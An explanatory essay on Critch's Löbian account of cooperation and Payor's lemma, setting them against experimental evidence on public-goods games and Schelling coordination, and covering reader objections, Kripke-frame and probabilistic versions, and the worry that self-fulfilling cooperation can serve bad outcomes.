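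The other part of the functional claim is that the expectation comes true, which the shortfall in contributions can prevent. Suppose that everyone in a group gives 80% of what they expect the others to give, and then expects whatever the others gave last time. If they start by expecting 10 tokens, they give 8, then 6.4, then about 5.1. Only an expectation of zero would be exactly right. If everyone instead gave exactly what they expected from the others, any shared expectation from 0 to 20 would come true, so matching alone would not determine how much the group gave. Fischbacher and colleagues expected contributions to "spiral downwards" in repeated games because of the bias toward giving less than others and the presence of free riders.

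Critch's climb with Bob is the same process with the opposite bias. Each tries to be a little nicer than the other, so they end at the top of the scale. They would have ended at the bottom if each had tried to be a little less nice.

But for the six students who gave less once the others gave a lot, expecting a great deal of cooperation was a reason to hold back. Merton calls predictions that undermine themselves in this way "suicidal prophecies".

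A study of brain stimulation, *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, recorded both expectations and contributions over ten rounds. In the group that received only sham stimulation, people at first expected an average contribution of 6.18 and gave 4.93, almost exactly 80% of that. By the tenth round they expected 3.11 and gave 3.14, so their expectations had become accurate but had also fallen by half. Contributions declined much more slowly than the 80% rule would predict, since under that rule they would have fallen below 1 by then.

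This evidence comes from anonymous games, whereas Critch writes about friends and family who can see one another and will meet again. In a more direct test of the Löbian account, experimenters would truthfully tell the members of a group that each of them will cooperate if they expect the rest to, without telling them what anyone expects. The logic of the theorem implies that this information should be enough for them to cooperate, while Merton's account allows either outcome.

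### A threshold and a starting point

Three years later, Critch described another process in which expectations reinforce themselves. His February 2026 essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, begins with a puzzle in the style of the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people have agreed to meet in Paris the next day but have not said where or when, and they cannot contact each other. Critch guesses that most readers will pick the Eiffel Tower at noon. They will be more confident if the whole city's phone network is down, because each person then knows that the other has to guess too. Adding ten random strangers who are all trying to join the largest group should make them more confident still, since a large group's most common choice is easier to predict than one person's choice.

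Now suppose that people dislike the walk and will make it only if they are confident enough of finding the others. As the number of potential participants grows, each becomes surer of the most common choice and more likely to go. Knowing this about one another makes them even surer. Critch calls this the Schelling participation effect. It works only above some threshold of individual confidence, and it needs what he calls a "base case", such as the fame of the Eiffel Tower. The base case depends on the people involved. One commenter, who had lived in Paris for most of his life, first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame.

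Critch doesn't mention Löb's theorem in the essay. He relates the effect to research on critical mass, in which people's willingness to act depends on how many others they expect to act. The essay therefore can't count as further support for his 2023 account. Meeting in Paris is also an easier problem than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because nobody gains by staying away while the others meet, whereas a free rider in the token experiment does gain.

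The two accounts also differ on whether people's initial expectations matter. Under Löb's theorem, c follows from □c→c alone, whatever the agents expected beforehand. In Paris, initial expectations can decide the outcome. Suppose each person will walk to the tower only if they expect at least 60% of the others to go. If they all start out expecting 70%, everyone goes, and if they all start out expecting 50%, nobody does. Either result would be a reason to expect the same next time, so this model, unlike the theorem, allows for both the trusted bank and the bank run. Critch's 2023 example also starts favourably, since the group has already begun to feel wholesome to him when Ψ appears.

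## What did readers object to, and does Payor's lemma do better?

Readers of LessWrong responded far more to Critch's mathematics than to his claims about people. In June 2026, his page on the forum listed the party argument with 23 points (a tally of readers' votes) and eight comments, and the post on cooperative feelings with 23 points and no comments. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, which he posted on 5 February 2023, had 136 points and 34 comments. Most of the objections to Löbian cooperation therefore concern programs, and it isn't obvious how far they apply to people.

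The February post replaces Löb's theorem with a shorter result by James Payor, who joined the discussion under the post and was himself unhappy with the Löbian approach.

### Payor's lemma

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and let □ mean "the group verifies that". Critch calls a group trustworthy if □x→x, that is, if it will cooperate once it has verified that it will. This can fail, he points out, because formal verifiers have bugs and groups of people misunderstand themselves. Payor's lemma is:

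If ⊢ □(□x→x)→x, then ⊢ x.

The assumption is that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy. The proof takes six lines, and Critch gave an English version of each line in a post on 2 March 2023.

| Line | In symbols | Reason | In English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊢ x→(□x→x) | True of any x by the meaning of "if" | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy |
| 2 | ⊢ □x→□(□x→x) | Line 1, necessitation and distributivity | If the group verifies that it will cooperate, it verifies that it is trustworthy |
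| 3 | ⊢ □(□x→x)→x | The assumption | If the group verifies that it is trustworthy, it will cooperate |
| 4 | ⊢ □x→x | Lines 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy |
| 5 | ⊢ □(□x→x) | Line 4 and necessitation | The group verifies that it is trustworthy |
| 6 | ⊢ x | Lines 3 and 5 | The group cooperates |

"Trustworthy" has a weaker meaning here than usual. By line 1, a group is trustworthy if it cooperates by luck or, trivially, if it never verifies anything.

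Critch applies the lemma to three agents, each with its own proof system that includes PA. Let A, B and C be the statements that the first, second and third agents cooperate, and let E be "all three cooperate". Write □₁, □₂ and □₃ for what each agent's system proves, and □ for what all three prove. The agents follow these rules:

- ⊢ □₁(□E→E)→A
- ⊢ □₂(□E→E)→B
- ⊢ □₃(□E→E)→C

Each agent cooperates if it can verify that the group is trustworthy. Together these rules give ⊢□(□E→E)→E. This is the lemma's assumption with E as x, so the lemma gives ⊢E. Critch mentions another set of strategies that leads to cooperation, but in its proof the first agent thinks about what the second thinks about the third, and so on.

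In Critch's account of the group that felt wholesome to him, the box stood for only one person's feeling. The theorem closes this gap because its box requires every member to have done the checking. But the ⊢ in front of each rule means the agents must also be able to prove how the others behave, which friends can't do.

### What the lemma saves and what it costs

Critch estimates that Payor's lemma takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. The six lines cover only the lemma, and applying it to three agents takes a few more. He doesn't itemise the 18, so "three times shorter" is a rough figure.

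More importantly, the lemma assumes less. It needs no self-referring sentence Ψ, because x already appears inside its own condition. It also doesn't need internal necessitation, the rule that matched nothing in Critch's description of his feelings. If people reason in either pattern, Payor's is easier to believe. But the proof still uses necessitation at line 5. In his summary of the proof, Critch says that the group is verifiably trustworthy "assuming we concluded all this using logic", but a group of people may be trustworthy without anyone having concluded that it is.

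In exchange, Payor's lemma assumes more about the agents. Löb's theorem assumes, for example, five flatmates who would each help clean the kitchen if they were sure that everyone would. Payor's lemma needs flatmates who start cleaning as soon as they know that they are a household of this kind, before anyone is sure that the cleaning will happen. Line 2 shows that this is weaker evidence to act on, since verified cooperation implies verified trustworthiness.

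For provability in PA, □(□x→x) and □x are equivalent, because PA can prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□x→x)→□x, and line 2 is the converse. An agent that waits for one therefore behaves like an agent that waits for the other. Payor's lemma can give different results only where Löb's theorem fails, which may include most human reasoning.

### Is a Löbian agent choosing anything?

Payor objected that Löbian cooperation is a bad model of a decision. He wanted agents to reason about how their actions affect their opponent, see that mutual cooperation is possible, and choose it. FairBot, which only searches for a proof, does none of this.

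He arrived at his alternative by imagining the opponent's thinking, while assuming that whenever the opponent checks whether he cooperates, the answer is yes. Let A now be "Alice cooperates" and B be "Bob cooperates", with □ meaning "it is provable that". Alice cooperates if □(□A→B), that is, if she can prove that Bob will cooperate whenever her own cooperation is provable. She doesn't have to follow Bob's thoughts about her thoughts about him, because she treats what Bob concludes about her as something she controls.

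Daniel Kokotajlo, another reader, objected to rules of this form. If Alice could prove that there is no proof of her cooperation, □A→B would follow trivially, and she would cooperate whatever Bob did. He thought this property self-destructive in most contexts and asked why an agent would ever adopt it. Payor replied that this never happens, because if PA proved ¬□A, it would also prove □A→A, then A by Löb's theorem, then □A, and so be inconsistent. He admitted that the construction may work "just because two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out" and thought the idea deserved better mathematics.

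Payor's answer is correct for two players who use PA, but it means that a rule designed to avoid Löb's theorem depends on the theorem for its safety. The protection is also easy to lose in the three-agent version. Suppose the third agent always defects and uses PA, while the first uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The first agent can prove that the third defects, and that PA therefore doesn't prove E. So □E is false, □E→E is true, and the first agent's rule makes it cooperate with a defector. Critch describes the cooperation as unexploitable, which is true if all three use PA, but not for every mixture of systems that the theorem allows.

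Limits on proof length raise a similar difficulty. Payor notes that a system cannot prove that a statement has no proof, but it can prove that the statement has none below a given length. When a reader asked about agents with limited resources, Critch conjectured that if a short proof shows that x is equivalent to "there is a long proof that a short proof of x would make x true", then x has a proof of medium length. He had not yet written out the calculations. Payor sketched a program that searches for longer and longer proofs and allows its opponent a constant number of extra steps to reason about it.

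In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, posted later in March 2023, Payor tried five variations. In the one he found cleanest for groups, the members agree on a trusted leader or process X, and each cooperates if X provably activates. X activates if it can prove that its provable activation would make everyone cooperate. He thought real groups could do something similar by trusting a few people whose reasoning the others can follow, and by raising the alarm when they can't follow it. He also warned that a single decision-maker is open to manipulation when the checking is unreliable. This advice is closer to how people run committees and teams than anything else written about the lemma, though it would be sensible even without the formal logic.

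By the end of the post, Payor had noticed that he could prove Löb's theorem by the same method, and he wrote that "maybe these are more like Löb than I thought". His proof uses a sentence X equivalent to □(X→p). Critch's Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ→p, so □Ψ is equivalent to □(□Ψ→p). This means □Ψ has the same form as X, and Payor's proof in effect still uses Critch's self-referring sentence. Payor later added that he thought his constructions were better founded than the Löbian ones, though he had no good account of why.

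Alice's rule is also equivalent to FairBot's. A comment under Critch's post derives FairBot's rule, A↔□B, from Alice's, A↔□(□A→B). If Alice cooperates, then □A and □□A both hold. She has also proved □A→B, so □B follows. Conversely, if □B, then □A→B is provable too, so she cooperates. Deriving Alice's rule from FairBot's requires Löb's theorem. *Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether every unexploitable program that cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot. A reply gives a counterexample, a program that cooperates if it is provable that the opponent's cooperation is provable. Payor's rule, however, is equivalent to FairBot's. It describes choosing better, but Alice makes the same moves as before.

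### I imagine you imagining me

The better description may still be useful. Sam Eisenstat, commenting on Critch's post, proved a version of the lemma using possible worlds, and his proof gives a picture of what the agents are doing. Some worlds are visible from others, and □P is true at a world if P is true at every world visible from it. Suppose the assumption □(□x→x)→x holds at every world but x fails at some world u. Then □(□x→x) also fails at u, so there is a world v visible from u where □x holds and x fails. Since x fails at v, the same reasoning gives a world visible from v where x fails. But □x holds at v, so x holds at every world visible from v. This is a contradiction, so x holds at every world.

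*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, posted on 9 March 2026, extends this to two players. "Kripke frames" are collections of worlds like these, named after the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose that Alice and Bob both follow Payor's rule and that Alice defects. Then in some world visible from the actual one, her cooperation is provable but Bob defects. Bob follows the rule there too, so in some world visible from that one, his cooperation is provable but Alice defects. But Alice's cooperation was provable in the previous world, so she must also cooperate in this one. This is a contradiction, so Alice can't defect in the actual world.

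The post interprets the first of these worlds as Alice's simulation of Bob, and the second as the simulated Bob's simulation of Alice. The regress stops there because the simulated Bob takes Alice's cooperation as given. Going two worlds deep "feels right" to the post's author, who compares it with how he thinks through such puzzles. The corresponding argument for the original FairBot went four worlds deep and needed a Löb sentence added by hand. His July 2026 follow-up, *How to read tableaux*, includes the diagram for a related FairBot proof mainly so that readers can see how messy it is.

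This is a claim about one person's introspection, much like Critch's claim about groups, but it is easier to believe. Many people can recognise "she'll help, because she'll assume I'm helping" in their own thinking, but few would recognise Ψ. The account is weaker on defection. Discussion under the March post showed that proving the program defects against a constant defector requires assuming consistency. The post's author had missed this because he had never tried that match. Another follow-up from July 2026 is titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot".

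### What happens under uncertainty

Provability is all or nothing, but people usually have degrees of confidence. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, makes this objection in *Comparing Payor and Löb* (November 2025). He calls □x belief and □(□x→x) trust, so Löb's theorem implies that anyone who trusts their belief in x already believes x. This is false for probabilistic belief. Suppose □ means "I am at least 90% sure that", and someone thinks there is a 2% chance that the whole street will turn out to clear the snow. They can be nearly certain of "if I am at least 90% sure that everyone will turn out, everyone will", because they know they aren't 90% sure.

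The puzzle about bank runs also disappears once the box stands for high probability, because neither of the depositors' two conditionals then forces a conclusion. Demski adds that Löbian cooperation is fragile even between programs. It can fail because one program uses a slightly stronger proof system than the other, even when both systems are almost certainly sound.

Payor's lemma does better here, at least as mathematics. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (March 2023), Demski read the box as a probability above some fixed threshold. Ordinary distributivity then fails, because someone who is 90% sure of x and 90% sure of x→y may be only 80% sure of y. But a weaker rule still holds. If x→y is a theorem, then y is at least as probable as x, so □x implies □y. Line 2 of Payor's proof needs only this rule, and the other lines still hold. The proof of Löb's theorem uses full distributivity to combine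 □□Ψ with □(□Ψ→p).

Demski's version depends heavily on two assumptions. The first, necessitation, requires the reasoner to be certain of every theorem, which no person or computer is. The second is that the probabilities also cover statements about those same probabilities, which leads back to paradox if handled carelessly. Yudhister Kumar addressed the second problem in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (November 2023). He argued that the lemma holds in an existing logic for self-referential probabilities, and that it gives group cooperation under uncertainty. In a note added later, he called the framing "somewhat confused" and asked readers not to take it literally, though he stood by some of the intuitions.

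Proving the lemma for probabilities doesn't yet produce an agent that can safely use it. Kokotajlo's problem returns, and Löb's theorem no longer prevents it. Suppose that the three agents cooperate when they are at least 90% sure that the group is trustworthy, and that the first knows the third always defects. The first is then sure that the group is not confident of cooperating, so it is also sure that □E→E, and it cooperates with a defector. Similarly, a person who followed the rule literally would turn up to clear the snow because they were certain that nobody expected anyone to come. A usable rule would have to depend on what would happen if the group were confident. Payor had wanted that kind of counterfactual from the start, but an ordinary "if" in logic doesn't capture it.

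Demski wrote in 2025 that he did not yet know how to derive a decision procedure for the probabilistic case. LessWrong's wiki entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic generalization as a possibility. Critch had already moved on to larger uses by the day after his English version of the lemma, when he linked to the February theorem in "Acausal normalcy", an essay about how parties with no contact might reason about one another.

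### Prophecies that nobody should fulfil

A commenter on Demski's 2025 post objected to the approving terms for □x→x, which Demski calls "reliability" and Critch calls "trustworthiness". The formula only describes a willingness to bring x about once one believes that x will happen. If x is bad, the commenter wrote, this is "harmful fatalism, following along with destiny rather than choosing it." For example, if a prediction market gives a high probability to some disaster, someone who responds by helping to cause it makes the forecast more accurate, when they should have been trying to lower the probability.

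Neither proof depends on x being good. If x is "all of us keep our prices high", a group of companies can be trustworthy in Critch's sense, and the same six lines prove x. Critch's examples of the party host and the wholesome group make the pattern look beneficial because he chose outcomes that everyone wanted.

The commenter proposes treating □x→x as a hope that a group might act on, and having the group's members judge whether that hope deserves their support. Payor's lemma then works like an assurance contract, in which people pledge money to a project if enough others do. Signing is easier than donating unconditionally, and the lemma shows that if everyone signs, the project gets its money. Demski's use of Löb's theorem also leaves room for this judgement, since his agent looks for a desirable x before arranging to make it true. The objection therefore applies more to Critch's vocabulary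 than to the mathematics. People who sign an assurance contract have normally decided that they want the project, and neither Löb's theorem nor Payor's lemma bears on that decision.
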